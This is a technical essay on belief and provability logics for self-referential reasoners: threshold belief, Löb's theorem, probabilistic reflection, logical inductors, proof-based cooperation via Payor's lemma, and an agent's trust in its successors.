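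Kurahashi leaves several related questions open. One is whether a reasoner with instantiation but without bounded completeness can prove pairwise consistency as a single sentence, even if it is also monotone. Another is whether a reasoner with uniform monotonicity can prove weak consistency. If it can, it could trust each bounded sentence separately but still could not have general trust.

A third question is about a weaker substitute for instantiation, which applies only to general statements the reasoner has already proved. If it has proved ∀x φ(x), it can prove ∀x Bφ(x). Kurahashi asks whether a reasoner can have this rule and bounded completeness, and also prove pairwise consistency as a single sentence. Such a reasoner would have general trust in checkable facts, and once it had proved a safety claim, it could also prove that it believes every instance of that claim.

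## What changes if belief means high probability?

A reasoner that believes whatever it considers probable enough keeps necessitation, monotonicity and pairwise consistency, but loses aggregation. It can know its own probabilities to within any positive error, which is enough to stop the proof of Löb's theorem. It cannot know them exactly, for the same reason that a reasoner with congruence and introspection cannot prove pairwise consistency. It can also trust itself in a weaker sense, by expecting its later probabilities to be a good guide to the truth.

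### Threshold belief

Let P(φ) be the probability the reasoner gives φ, and let t be a fixed threshold above one half, such as 0.95. The reasoner has a threshold belief in φ when P(φ) is at least t. If P obeys the laws of probability and gives every theorem probability 1, three principles follow.

- Necessitation: a theorem has probability 1, which is at least t.
- Monotonicity: if φ provably implies ψ, then ψ is at least as probable as φ.
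- Pairwise consistency: P(φ) and P(¬φ) add up to 1, so they cannot both be above one half.

Aggregation fails even in small examples. Van Eijck and Renne (2014), in *Belief as Willingness to Bet*, describe a race between three horses whose chances of winning are in the ratio 3:2:1. Suppose an agent believes whatever has a probability above one half. It believes that horse 1 or horse 2 will win (5/6), and that horse 1 or horse 3 will win (2/3). Together these imply that horse 1 will win, but that has a probability of exactly one half, so the agent does not believe it.

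Which closure rules hold depends on the threshold t. If t is below one half, as van Eijck and Renne point out, an agent can believe both φ and ¬φ without believing any contradiction, like the earlier two-world reasoner that believed anything it could not exclude. If t is 1, aggregation holds again, because when two statements each have probability 1, so does their conjunction. Heifetz and Mongin, in *The Modal Logic of Probability*, give axioms for statements of the form "the probability is at least a", and note that their system reduces to KD if a can only be 0 or 1.

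Threshold belief also obeys laws that do not follow from the three principles above. If each of n beliefs has a probability of at least t, the probability that at least one is false is at most n(1 − t). With a threshold of 0.95, any 19 beliefs are therefore consistent with one another, but 20 might not be. Van Eijck and Renne present a complete list of laws, which they credit to Wolfgang Lenzen, for beliefs with a probability above one half. They leave open what a complete list would be for higher thresholds.

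In these models, the agent knows its own probabilities exactly, so both kinds of introspection hold too. But like the neighbourhood models, they contain no sentence such as G, "I do not believe this sentence".

### The lottery and the preface

Henry Kyburg introduced the lottery paradox in 1961. In the version in *Possible World Partition Sequences* (2013), there are 100 tickets with equal chances, and exactly one will win. A reasoner with a threshold of 0.95 believes of each ticket that it will lose, since its probability of losing is 0.99. The reasoner also believes that one ticket will win. These 101 beliefs cannot all be true, so aggregation would make the reasoner believe a contradiction.

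Without aggregation, the reasoner stops well before that point. It believes that tickets 1 to 5 will all lose, which has a probability of exactly 0.95. It believes that ticket 6 will lose too, but not that all six will lose, because the probability of that is 0.94. A higher threshold only means the paradox needs more tickets. For a threshold of 0.9999, a lottery with 10,000 tickets is enough.

The preface paradox, which David Makinson published in 1965, remains even if nobody should believe that a ticket will lose just because the odds are against it. An author has checked every claim in her book and believes each one, but she writes in the preface that the book surely contains a mistake. Suppose the book makes 300 independent claims, each with a probability of 0.99. The probability that they are all true is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 0.049. With a threshold of 0.95, she believes every claim and also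 believes that at least one is false. Her evidence for each claim is ordinary research, and if that does not justify her beliefs, hardly anyone is justified in believing anything.

### Should a reasoner have aggregation?

Kyburg concluded that aggregation is at fault. Each belief in the lottery is well supported, but their conjunction is certainly false, so a conjunction can lack the support that each of its parts has. Similarly, if a plan has 100 independent steps, each with a 0.99 chance of being safe, the chance that the whole plan is safe is only about 0.37. A planner that believes each step is safe and follows aggregation would still believe that the whole plan is safe.

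The main argument for aggregation is that people use beliefs as premises, and most arguments have more than one premise. A detective who believes that the thief had a key, and that only the cook and the gardener had keys, wants to conclude that the thief was one of them. Without aggregation, holding those two beliefs does not commit the detective to the conclusion. Defenders add that it is normally a good criticism of someone to show that their beliefs contradict each other, but a person who rejects aggregation can admit the contradiction and keep the beliefs.

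A reasoner that keeps track of its probabilities can solve much of this problem. If two premises each have a probability of at least 0.99, any conclusion that follows from them has a probability of at least 0.98, so short arguments from highly probable premises still work. Long arguments need a separate calculation. But a reasoner that remembers only which sentences it believes, not their probabilities, cannot tell which inferences are safe.

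*Possible World Partition Sequences* describes a way to keep aggregation in the 100-ticket lottery. The reasoner considers the tickets one at a time. It accepts that a ticket will lose if its chance of winning is at most 1/99, and treats everything it has accepted as certain when it considers the next ticket. The first ticket has a 1/100 chance, so the reasoner accepts that it will lose. The second then has a 1/99 chance, so the reasoner accepts that it will lose too. Each remaining ticket now has a 1/98 chance, which is above the limit, so the reasoner accepts nothing more. Its beliefs are consistent and it can combine them, but they depend on which two tickets it considered first.

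Gratzl, Klein and Roy, in *Introspection, Normality and Agglomeration*, propose a requirement between full aggregation and none. They reject full aggregation because it would fill a reasoner's limited memory with pointless conjunctions. Instead they require pairwise agglomerativity, meaning that any two beliefs must be compatible. For a monotone reasoner this is the same as pairwise consistency, which means never believing both a proposition and its negation. If two beliefs φ and ψ were incompatible, ψ would imply ¬φ, so the reasoner would believe both φ and ¬φ. Threshold belief therefore satisfies the requirement.

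The requirement can be strengthened to cover groups of three or more beliefs. A threshold of 0.95 guarantees it for groups of up to 19. Gratzl and colleagues consider such versions plausible but demanding, because the reasoner has to find and repair violations. A reasoner with 1,000 beliefs has 499,500 pairs to check, and more than 166 million groups of three. The strongest version requires that all the reasoner's beliefs can be true at once, which threshold belief violates in the lottery.

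Pairwise agglomerativity is a much weaker requirement than high probability. Suppose each of n players in a tournament was due to play every other player once, but one match was cancelled. A reasoner believes of each player that he or she was due to play in the cancelled match. Any two of these beliefs can both be true, because the match could have been between those two players. But exactly two of the n beliefs are true, so the probabilities of all n beliefs add up to 2, and at least one belief has a probability of 2/n or less. With 100 players, at least one belief has a probability of 0.02 or less. Gratzl and colleagues use a model with this structure to show that beliefs can satisfy necessitation, monotonicity and pairwise consistency even if some of them must be very improbable.

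### Löb's theorem with probabilities

In 2013, Stuart Armstrong worked through Löb's proof with probabilities in place of beliefs. The reasoner can prove things about its own probabilities. Three conditions replace the usual closure rules, with the numbers a, b and c measuring error.

- Necessitation: if φ is provable, then so is P(φ) ≥ 1 − c, for any positive c.
- Introspection: if P(φ) ≥ 1 − a, then the sentence "P(φ) ≥ 1 − a − b" has a probability of at least 1 − c, for any positive b and c.
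- Distribution: if P(φ → ψ) ≥ 1 − a and P(φ) ≥ 1 − b, then P(ψ) ≥ 1 − a − b.

In the distribution condition the errors add up, because ψ can be false only if φ or φ → ψ is false. The introspection condition lets the reasoner know its own probability only to within b, but with near certainty.

Suppose the reasoner can prove that φ is true if its probability is at least 0.9. Let λ mean "if this sentence has a probability of at least 0.95, then φ". The reasoner proves each of these lines:

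| Line | Sentence | Justification |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | If P(φ) ≥ 0.9, then φ. | Assumption |
| 2 | λ ↔ (P(λ) ≥ 0.95 → φ) | Fixed-point lemma |
| 3 | If P(λ) ≥ 0.96, then P(P(λ) ≥ 0.95 → φ) ≥ 0.95. | Necessitation and distribution, from line 2 |
| 4 | If P(λ) ≥ 0.96, then P(P(λ) ≥ 0.95) ≥ 0.99. | Introspection |
| 5 | If P(λ) ≥ 0.96, then P(φ) ≥ 0.94. | Distribution, from lines 3 and 4 |
| 6 | If P(λ) ≥ 0.96, then φ. | Lines 5 and 1 |

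The next step in Löb's proof would be to conclude λ, but that requires proving that φ holds if P(λ) is at least 0.95, and line 6 covers only probabilities of at least 0.96. The reasoner can shrink the gap by choosing smaller errors, so it can prove line 6 for 0.951 or 0.9501, but never for 0.95. If introspection had no error b, line 4 would hold for 0.95 too. The reasoner would then prove λ, conclude by necessitation that P(λ) is at least 0.95, and so prove φ.

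This shows only that one proof fails. Armstrong also gave a counterexample to the theorem itself, for a reasoner that knows that P(φ) and P(¬φ) sum to 1. Let φ be 0 = 1. The reasoner proves ¬φ, so by necessitation it proves that P(¬φ) is at least 0.9, and hence that P(φ) is at most 0.1. This refutes "P(φ) ≥ 0.95", so the reasoner can prove "if P(φ) ≥ 0.95, then φ". If Löb's theorem held here, the reasoner would also prove 0 = 1, which no consistent reasoner does.

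As with the MNP4 reasoner, the counterexample uses a sentence that the reasoner has refuted, so it does not show that the reasoner can trust its beliefs about open questions. Montague's theorem still applies to threshold belief, because its proof uses no closure rule except necessitation. So the reasoner cannot prove every instance of "if P(φ) ≥ t, then φ".

### Why exact self-knowledge is impossible

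Armstrong concluded that a reasoner cannot have introspection without the error b and also know that the probabilities of φ and ¬φ add up to 1. This is a probabilistic version of Kurahashi's theorem that congruence and introspection exclude provable pairwise consistency. The two arguments match line by line if Bφ means P(φ) ≥ t:

| Line | Kurahashi's proof | With probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | G ↔ ¬BG | G is equivalent to P(G) < t. |
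| 2 | BG → B¬BG, by congruence | If P(G) ≥ t, then P(¬BG) ≥ t, because equivalent sentences have the same probability. |
| 3 | BG → BBG, by introspection | If P(G) ≥ t, then P(BG) ≥ t, because the reasoner knows its own probabilities. |
| 4 | ¬(BBG ∧ B¬BG), by pairwise consistency | P(BG) and P(¬BG) add up to 1, which is less than 2t. |
| 5 | ¬BG | P(G) < t |
| 6 | G | G |
| 7 | BG, by necessitation | P(G) ≥ t |

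Lines 5 and 7 contradict each other in both columns.

Kurahashi's theorem is about provability predicates, whereas a threshold reasoner also believes things it has not proved. The proof still works, because it uses only the fact that the reasoner believes its theorems. A second difference is that Armstrong's conditions give congruence only up to a small error. The probability in line 2 is then slightly below t, but introspection without b makes P(BG) as close to 1 as we like, so the two probabilities still add up to more than 1.

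Armstrong reached the result through Löb's proof, which combines beliefs using distribution. The table shows that this is unnecessary and gives a stronger conclusion. Lines 2 and 4 imply that if the reasoner believes G, it gives BG a probability of at most 1 − t. So with a threshold of 0.95, the reasoner cannot obey any law guaranteeing that, if it believes G, it assigns more than 5% probability to the claim that it believes G.

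The contradiction disappears if the reasoner can be slightly wrong about its own probabilities. Suppose P(G) is exactly 0.95, where G means "my probability for this sentence is below 0.95". The reasoner can be certain that its probability for G lies between 0.949 and 0.951, and 95% confident that it is below 0.95. Since the probability is exactly 0.95, G is false, but the reasoner believes it.

### Approximate self-knowledge

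If a margin of error is to help a reasoner avoid Löb's theorem, it has to be in the right place. *Trusting Yourself (Formally)* examines whether a reasoner could avoid the theorem by being only 99% confident in itself. The post starts from calibration, meaning that in the cases where the reasoner will give a sentence probability p, it should expect the sentence to be true a fraction p of the time. It then allows this fraction to be off by 0.01 and checks whether a contradiction remains.

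A problem does remain if the reasoner knows its future probabilities will come from a finite list. For example, the reasoner might report probabilities only as whole percentages and consider the sentence "at noon tomorrow, I will give this sentence a probability below 50%". If it reports 30%, the sentence is certain to be true, when calibration requires it to be true 30% of the time. If it reports 70%, the sentence is certain to be false. Every other possible report also fails to match. To count as calibrated, the reasoner would have to give each report probability zero, although it is certain to make one of them. Letting the reasoner trust its beliefs only approximately does not help, because the problem comes from knowing exactly what those beliefs are.

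Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász blurred the reasoner's self-knowledge instead, in work that MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) introduces. No expressive language can define truth for its own sentences, by a theorem of Alfred Tarski, but they showed that a language can contain a symbol for its own probability function. The function P obeys this reflection principle for every sentence φ and all rational numbers a and b:

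If a < P(φ) < b, then P("a < P(φ) < b") = 1.

The P inside the quotation marks is a symbol in the reasoner's language, and the P outside is the actual function. The principle means that if an open interval contains the reasoner's actual probability for a sentence, the reasoner is certain that it does. The reasoner need not be certain of the exact value.

The converse cannot hold as well. *Walkthrough of "Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic"* explains why, using a sentence that means "my probability for this sentence is below 1". If the principle held in both directions, the sentence's probability would be below 1 exactly when the reasoner was certain that it was below 1. Being certain of that means being certain of the sentence itself, so its probability would be below 1 exactly when it equaled 1, which is a contradiction.

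*Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* illustrates the principle with the sentence "You assign this statement a probability less than 30%." The reasoner has to assign it exactly 30%, because with a higher probability it would be certain that the sentence is false, and with a lower one it would be certain that the sentence is true. At 30%, it is sure that the probability it assigns is between 0.2999 and 0.30001, and considers it 30% likely that this probability is slightly below 0.3.

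### What Christiano and colleagues proved

The proof that such a function exists uses a fixed-point theorem from topology. It starts with a consistent theory T that does not mention P, and with the set of all probability assignments that obey the laws of probability and give every theorem of T probability 1.

1. For any such assignment P, list all the true statements of the form "a < P(φ) < b".
2. Find all the assignments that give every statement on this list probability 1. There is at least one, because we can take a model of T and interpret the symbol P as the assignment we started with.
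3. The sets that result from step 2 satisfy the conditions of Kakutani's theorem, by which at least one assignment must belong to its own set.
4. That assignment is certain of every statement on its own list, which is the reflection principle.

The proof is non-constructive: it shows that a suitable assignment P exists but gives no way to compute it. No algorithm could compute P, even approximately. P gives every theorem of T probability 1 and every refutable sentence probability 0, so an algorithm that approximated P could separate the theorems from the refutable sentences, which is impossible for a consistent theory that contains arithmetic. *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* says that an agent would need a computable version of the result to use it, and that the Löbian obstacle remains until there is one.

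The result does show that Armstrong's introspection condition is consistent, if we read "provable" as "certain". Take any φ and any positive a, b and c. If P(φ) is above 1 − a − b, then by the reflection principle the reasoner is certain of this. By the same principle, it is certain that it gives "P(φ) > 1 − a − b" a probability above 1 − c, so the condition holds. Otherwise P(φ) is below 1 − a. The reasoner is certain of that too, so it is certain that the condition does not apply. If b were zero, the argument would not cover the case where P(φ) is exactly 1 − a.

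So the reasoner is certain of each instance of the condition. But it cannot be certain of its reflection principle as a single statement about all sentences and intervals. Let G now mean "my probability for this sentence is below 1". If P(G) were below 1, then by the reflection principle the reasoner would be certain that P(G) < 1. This is equivalent to G, so it would be certain of G too, and P(G) would be 1. P(G) must therefore be 1. If the reasoner were certain that it obeys the principle and the laws of probability, it would reach the same conclusion by the same argument. It would then be certain that P(G) is 1, and so that G is false, which contradicts P(G) being 1.

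A later post, *Reflective probabilistic logic cannot assign positive probability to its own coherence*, shows that such a reasoner must give probability zero to the claim that it obeys both. If it gave the claim any positive probability, it could gain more self-knowledge by supposing the claim true and updating its other beliefs. The post also mentions a different probability function that assigns probability 1 to the claim that it obeys the principle but does not obey it.

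*How to express self-referential probability* instead states introspection using a truth predicate. Under this law, if it is true that P(φ) is at least a given number, then the reasoner is certain that this is true. Gorbow similarly put a truth predicate between knowledge and the sentence known.

Approximate self-knowledge does not make an agent's plans reliable. Fallenstein and Soares (2014) report in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* that Christiano and colleagues' system is subject to the procrastination paradox. Suppose an agent must press a button eventually, but it does not matter when. The agent trusts its successor to get the button pressed, so it leaves the task to the successor, which does the same. MIRI's *New paper* (2014) describes the result as an agent that puts off an important task forever. *Reflective oracles and the procrastination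 paradox* discusses the same failure in reflective oracles, which are imaginary devices, based on Christiano's logic, that answer questions about programs able to consult the same device.

### Logical inductors

A reasoner that obeys the laws of probability exactly must already know every theorem. If the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, the reasoner must be at least as sure of that as it is that 1 + 1 = 2. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) begins with this problem and describes a reasoner that learns such facts over time and can be run on a computer.

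A logical inductor updates its probabilities every day while a slow process supplies it with proved theorems. Its probability for a sentence φ works like the price of a share that pays $1 if φ is true and nothing if φ is false. A reasoner counts as a logical inductor if no polynomial-time trading strategy can make unlimited profits from these prices while risking only a limited amount. All of a logical inductor's other properties follow from this condition, because a lasting pattern of errors would give some trader a way to make money.

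For example, suppose that for each day n there is a sentence that means "on day n, the probability of this sentence is below 80%". If the price of a share in that sentence were clearly below 80 cents, the share would be sure to pay $1, so traders would buy it. If the price were clearly above 80 cents, they would sell. The price therefore approaches 80 cents, and no efficient trader can tell whether it will end up slightly above or below. Christiano's function treats the 30% sentence the same way, but here a computable procedure produces the numbers. A logical inductor also learns its own probabilities, with an error that shrinks over time.

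The self-trust theorem is about the probability Qₙ that the reasoner will give to a sentence φₙ on some later day f(n). It states that

Eₙ(1(φₙ) · Ind(Qₙ > pₙ)) ≳ pₙ · Eₙ(Ind(Qₙ > pₙ)).

Here Eₙ is what the reasoner expects on day n, and 1(φₙ) is 1 if φₙ is true and 0 if it is false. Ind(Qₙ > pₙ) is 0 if Qₙ is at most pₙ, and rises steadily to 1 as Qₙ goes from pₙ to slightly above it. The sign ≳ means the left side is at least as large as the right, apart from an error that approaches zero as n grows. Dividing both sides by the last factor shows, roughly, that if the reasoner supposes it will later give φ a probability above p, it now gives φ a probability of at least p.

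So even if a logical inductor currently doubts φ, it assigns φ a probability of at least 95% on the supposition that it will later be more than 95% sure of φ. This applies to sentences it has neither proved nor refuted, which is where the chess player needed self-trust. It does not conflict with Montague's theorem, because the inductor never concludes that φ is true just because it will believe φ.

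Ind must rise gradually. Let φ be the sentence "I will later give this sentence a probability below 50%". If the reasoner supposes that it will later give φ a probability of 50% or more, it should consider φ false, but a theorem with a sharp cutoff would require it to give φ at least 50%. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a later treatment of logical inductors, describes the actual theorem as giving the reasoner only limited-precision access to its future beliefs.

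A logical inductor can also learn to trust the theory that supplies its theorems. For any computable function f, it becomes nearly certain by day n that Peano arithmetic has no proof of a contradiction with at most f(n) symbols, provided Peano arithmetic is consistent. Garrabrant and colleagues admit that this alone is unimpressive, since a program could do as well by assuming every theory is consistent until someone refutes it. But a logical inductor also learns to distrust inconsistent theories long before it could find the contradictions. The probability it assigns to the general statement "Peano arithmetic is consistent" never approaches 1, because the axioms do not settle the question.

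These guarantees hold only in the long run. On any given day, a logical inductor gives probability 0 to all but finitely many sentences, so its threshold beliefs violate necessitation. Threshold beliefs based on its limiting probabilities would satisfy necessitation, monotonicity and pairwise consistency, but the inductor never reaches those probabilities. It would still be a logical inductor if we replaced all its probabilities on day 23 with zeros.

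The self-trust theorem also barely constrains future beliefs that the reasoner thinks it is very unlikely to hold. The theorem's error is a fixed amount on each day, and for such beliefs both sides of the inequality are close to zero. The theorem applies to series of sentences that a program can write down efficiently, and it gives no date by which the reasoner will trust its future belief in a particular sentence. Garrabrant and colleagues note that the known bounds on the speed of learning are poor, and that their algorithm wastes computing power, cannot select which questions to work on, and is "ultimately impractical".

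## Which useful self-referential arguments survive without aggregation?

Programs that read each other's code can prove that they will cooperate, even if their beliefs do not obey aggregation. The original proof used Löb's theorem, which needs aggregation and positive introspection. A later proof instead uses Payor's lemma, which needs only necessitation and monotonicity. But one way of using the lemma lets a defector exploit reasoners that can prove their own consistency.

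### Cooperation by Löb's theorem

In the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose once whether to cooperate or defect. Both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection, but each does better by defecting whatever the other does, so classical game theory predicts that both defect. That prediction can change if the players are programs that read each other's code before choosing. For example, a program could cooperate only with exact copies of itself, but it would defect against a program that differs only in formatting.

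Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, study a more flexible program called FairBot, which cooperates exactly when it can prove that its opponent cooperates with it. Suppose two FairBots meet, and let c₁ and c₂ mean that the first and the second cooperate. Mutual defection looks possible, since each might fail to find a proof about the other. But they can prove each of these lines:

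1. Bc₂ → c₁ and Bc₁ → c₂, from their code.
2. B(c₁ ∧ c₂) → (Bc₁ ∧ Bc₂), by monotonicity.
3. B(c₁ ∧ c₂) → (c₁ ∧ c₂), from lines 1 and 2.
4. c₁ ∧ c₂, by Löb's theorem.

If its theory proves only truths, FairBot is also unexploitable, meaning it never cooperates with an opponent that defects. It has to search through proofs of any length, but Critch (2016) proved a version of Löb's theorem for searches with a limit on proof length. Two FairBots with the same limit cooperate if the limit is high enough, though *Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026) lists how high it must be as an open problem. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, have since checked cooperation by limited proof search in the proof-checking language Lean.

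A reasoner without Löb's theorem can't get past line 3. If the two FairBots are identical, c₁ and c₂ are the same sentence c, and their code gives c ↔ Bc. The sentence 0 = 0 satisfies this equivalence by necessitation. For an MNP4 reasoner, which lacks aggregation but can prove its weak consistency, 0 = 1 also satisfies it, because the reasoner can refute both 0 = 1 and B(0 = 1). The equivalence therefore holds for both a program that provably cooperates and one that provably defects. The same is true for a KD reasoner, which lacks introspection.

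### Payor's lemma

Critch, Dennis and Russell conjectured in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (2022) that Löb's theorem has a proof that does not use the auxiliary sentence λ. James Payor found a different result that doesn't need λ, which Critch published in *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem* (2023):

If B(Bx → x) → x is provable, then x is provable.

| Line | Sentence | Justification |
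|---|---|---|
| 1 | x → (Bx → x) | Tautology |
| 2 | Bx → B(Bx → x) | Monotonicity, from line 1 |
| 3 | B(Bx → x) → x | Assumption |
| 4 | Bx → x | Lines 2 and 3 |
| 5 | B(Bx → x) | Necessitation, from line 4 |
| 6 | x | Lines 5 and 3 |

Critch justifies line 2 by necessitation and distribution, but monotonicity is enough because line 1 is provable. The lemma therefore holds in the non-normal logic MN, which has only monotonicity and necessitation.

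Congruence cannot replace monotonicity, even with aggregation and introspection. Take a neighbourhood model with three worlds a, b and c, where x is true only at a. Let the lists at a and b contain {a}, {a, b} and {a, b, c}, and let the list at c contain only {a, b, c}. This model satisfies necessitation, aggregation and introspection. The reasoner believes x at a and b, so Bx → x is true exactly at a and c. No list contains {a, c}, so B(Bx → x) is false everywhere. The lemma's assumption is therefore true everywhere, but x is false at b and c.

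*Payor's Lemma in Natural Language* (2023) reads x as "everyone in the group cooperates". Then Bx → x means that the group is trustworthy, in the sense that it will cooperate if it verifies that it will. The lemma assumes that the group will cooperate if it verifies that it is trustworthy. This is stronger than Löb's assumption, Bx → x, which line 4 derives from it. For example, an MNP4 reasoner can prove B(0 = 1) → 0 = 1, but not Payor's assumption for 0 = 1.

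### Two programs and three programs

Payor also proposed a new rule for a program in the two-player game. The program cooperates exactly when it can prove "if I provably cooperate, my opponent cooperates", so c₁ ↔ B(Bc₁ → c₂). *Inside the mind of a fair player cooperating* (2026) uses the word "betrayal" for defecting against someone who provably cooperates. In these terms, the program cooperates when it can prove that its opponent will not betray it. If both programs follow this rule, they can prove that they cooperate:

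1. c₂ → (Bc₁ → c₂), a tautology.
2. Bc₂ → B(Bc₁ → c₂), by monotonicity from line 1.
3. Bc₂ → c₁, from line 2 and the first program's rule.
4. B(Bc₂ → c₁), by necessitation from line 3.
5. c₂, from line 4 and the second program's rule.

Line 3 means that the first program never betrays the second. The second program can prove this, so it cooperates. Swapping the programs gives c₁. Like the lemma, this argument uses only monotonicity and necessitation.

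Critch's theorem extends cooperation to groups. Suppose three agents each have their own proof system, an extension of Peano arithmetic, with belief operators B₁, B₂ and B₃. Let e be c₁ ∧ c₂ ∧ c₃, "everyone cooperates", and let Bₐₗₗφ mean that all three believe φ. Each agent cooperates if it can prove that the group is trustworthy, Bₐₗₗe → e. The proof then has three lines:

1. B₁(Bₐₗₗe → e) → c₁, and likewise for the second and third agents.
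2. Bₐₗₗ(Bₐₗₗe → e) → e, by combining the three parts of line 1.
3. e, by Payor's lemma for Bₐₗₗ.

Line 3 requires Bₐₗₗ to obey necessitation and monotonicity, which it does if each agent's operator does. If φ is provable, each agent provably believes it, so Bₐₗₗφ is provable. If φ → ψ is provable and all three agents believe φ, then each also believes ψ by its own monotonicity. No agent needs aggregation or introspection, and the agents need not have identical closure rules. For example, an MNP4 reasoner could join two KD reasoners.

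### Cooperating with a defector

The group rule has a weakness. Suppose the third agent always defects, so the other two can refute e. If they can also prove that not all the agents believe e, then Bₐₗₗe → e is provable simply because its antecedent is false. The first two agents then cooperate, and the third exploits them. According to comments on Critch's post, Löb's theorem prevents this, because an agent using ordinary provability can never prove that a sentence has no proof.

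Reasoners that can prove their own consistency lose that protection. MNP4 and KD reasoners obey the Rosser rule, so once they refute e, they can prove they do not believe it. Under the group rule, they would knowingly cooperate with a program that always defects.

Payor's two-player rule avoids this problem. Suppose the first program cooperates and its beliefs are exactly its theorems. Then it has proved Bc₁ → c₂. By necessitation it can prove B(Bc₁ → c₂), and so c₁. Applying necessitation again gives Bc₁, and c₂ follows. So the program cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent does, and if its theory proves only truths, the opponent does cooperate.

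| The program cooperates if it can prove that … | Do two copies provably cooperate? | Against a program that always defects |
|---|---|---|
| its opponent cooperates (FairBot) | Yes, if Löb's theorem holds | It defects |
| its opponent cooperates if it provably cooperates itself (Payor) | Yes, with monotonicity and necessitation | It defects |
| everyone cooperates if everyone provably does (Critch) | Yes, with monotonicity and necessitation | It defects under the usual closure rules, but cooperates if it obeys the Rosser rule |

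The "it defects" entries assume that the program's theory is consistent, which the program cannot always prove. *Payorian cooperation is easy with Kripke frames* (2026) needs a consistency assumption to prove that Payor's program defects against a constant defector, and describes this need as surprising.

Under the usual closure rules, Payor's program uses a rule equivalent to FairBot's. *Is there only one FairBot* (2026) proves this in GL, the logic of ordinary provability. Payor had already added a note to *Some constructions for proof-based cooperation without Löb* (2023) saying that his constructions might be closer to Löb's theorem than he had thought. The proof of equivalence uses Löb's theorem, so the two rules can differ for reasoners without it. Payor's version is most useful for these reasoners.

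Even in GL, Payor's version has a simpler proof. *Payorian cooperation is easy with Kripke frames* assumes that a program defects and follows the consequences from one possible world to the next until they contradict each other. This takes two worlds for Payor's version and four for FairBot's. But Kripke models always satisfy aggregation, so this comparison cannot show that Payor's version works without it.

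### Probabilistic versions

Löb's proof breaks down for threshold belief, but in March 2023 Abram Demski pointed out that Payor's proof does not. Let Bφ mean that P(φ) is above a fixed threshold p. Demski made two assumptions:

- If φ is provable, then so is P(φ) = 1.
- If φ → ψ is provable, then so is P(φ) ≤ P(ψ).

The first assumption gives necessitation and the second gives monotonicity, so all six lines hold with the same threshold. Demski did not show that a reasoner able to form self-referential sentences can consistently satisfy both assumptions and the laws of probability.

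In *Self-Referential Probabilistic Logic Admits the Payor's Lemma*, Kumar (2023) tried to settle this with the probability function of Christiano and colleagues, which gives probability 1 to correct statements of its own values to within any margin of error. Kumar treated "has probability 1" and "is provable" as equivalent. Demski objected that they are not, because the function must give probability 1 to the sentence "my probability for this sentence is below 1", which is neither true nor provable. In 2024 Kumar added a note calling the post's framing "somewhat confused", but stood by some of its core intuitions.

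Replacing "provable" with "certain" throughout does not fully repair the argument, because monotonicity can fail at the belief threshold p. Suppose the reasoner is certain that x implies y, and gives x and y each a probability of exactly p. It may not be certain whether either probability is above p, so it may doubt that believing x implies believing y.

A different function shows that Demski's assumptions are nevertheless consistent. Its construction starts with the longest consistent run of Peano arithmetic's axioms, as in Feferman's predicate. It then goes through all sentences in order, accepting each one that is consistent with the axioms in the run and everything accepted so far, and accepting its negation otherwise. Accepted sentences get probability 1 and all others get 0. Peano arithmetic can prove that these probabilities obey the usual laws and, for each of its theorems, that the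 theorem is accepted, so both assumptions follow. Averaging two such functions, built from different orderings of the sentences, gives some sentences a probability of ½. No program can compute these probabilities, and they don't measure evidence, so the construction shows only that the assumptions are consistent.

Kumar also proves a version of Critch's group theorem with a separate threshold for each agent. All the agents cooperate if each cooperates whenever its probability that the group is trustworthy exceeds its own threshold. The group rule still has the same weakness. If one member always defects, the others give e probability 0. By the reflection principle, they are certain that this probability is below the threshold, so they are certain that Bₐₗₗe → e, and they cooperate with the defector.

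### What the lemma does not provide

Payor's lemma does not allow a reasoner to accept Bφ → φ in general. In *Comparing Payor & Löb* (2025), Demski calls Bx → x "reliability" and B(Bx → x) "trust". By Löb's theorem, a reasoner trusts x only if it already believes x. Payor's lemma applies where trust in x would make x true. A program can arrange this if x is about its own choice, because its code can make it cooperate when it finds the right proof. But if x is "this plan is safe", a planner's trust in its own judgment does not make the plan safe, so the planner normally cannot prove the lemma's assumption.

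The planner cannot assume B(Bφ → φ) → φ for every sentence φ, because the lemma would then let it prove every φ, including 0 = 1. Where the lemma applies, the reasoner proves x, and Bx → x follows trivially.

Demski still sees the lemma as a more promising basis than Löb's theorem for decisions under uncertainty. Löb's theorem equates trust with belief, but someone can be confident that their probability for x is accurate while thinking x unlikely. But so far the lemma has produced only fixed strategies for games in which "cooperate" already has a meaning. Demski has tried to turn it into a general procedure for choosing actions but has not found one that works with probabilities.

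## What do the closure rules imply for trust in successors?

A reasoner cannot fully trust a successor that believes everything the reasoner can prove, whichever closure rules the two obey. It can still trust its successors in a more limited way. To adopt a successor's conclusions, it needs monotonicity if it can prove that the successor is reliable, and both monotonicity and aggregation if it merely believes that the successor is reliable.

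### The tiling model

In the model of Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, an agent takes an action only after proving that the action leads to its goal. One possible action is to build a successor with the same goal and the same rule for acting. Let γ(a) mean "action a leads to the goal". To approve the successor, the agent would argue as follows, for every action a at once:

1. If the successor takes action a, it has proved γ(a). The agent can read this off the successor's code.
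2. If the successor has proved γ(a), then γ(a) is true.
3. So if the successor takes action a, the goal is reached.

Line 2 is reflection, Bγ(a) → γ(a), because the successor proves things in the same way as the agent. The agent could do without reflection by predicting what the successor will do and proving γ(a) itself, but then it would have little need for a successor. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff therefore adopt what they call the Vingean principle. As Demski and colleagues state it, a result about trust must allow for an agent that cannot predict what its successor will do. So line 2 must cover sentences the agent has neither proved nor refuted.

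A proof of consistency does not establish line 2. If the agent can prove pairwise consistency, it knows that a successor that has proved γ(a) has not also proved ¬γ(a), but γ(a) could still be false. If the agent can show that an action will miss the goal, the Rosser rule lets it prove that the successor will not take that action. The agent has no such assurance about actions it cannot judge itself, which are the ones it wants a successor for.

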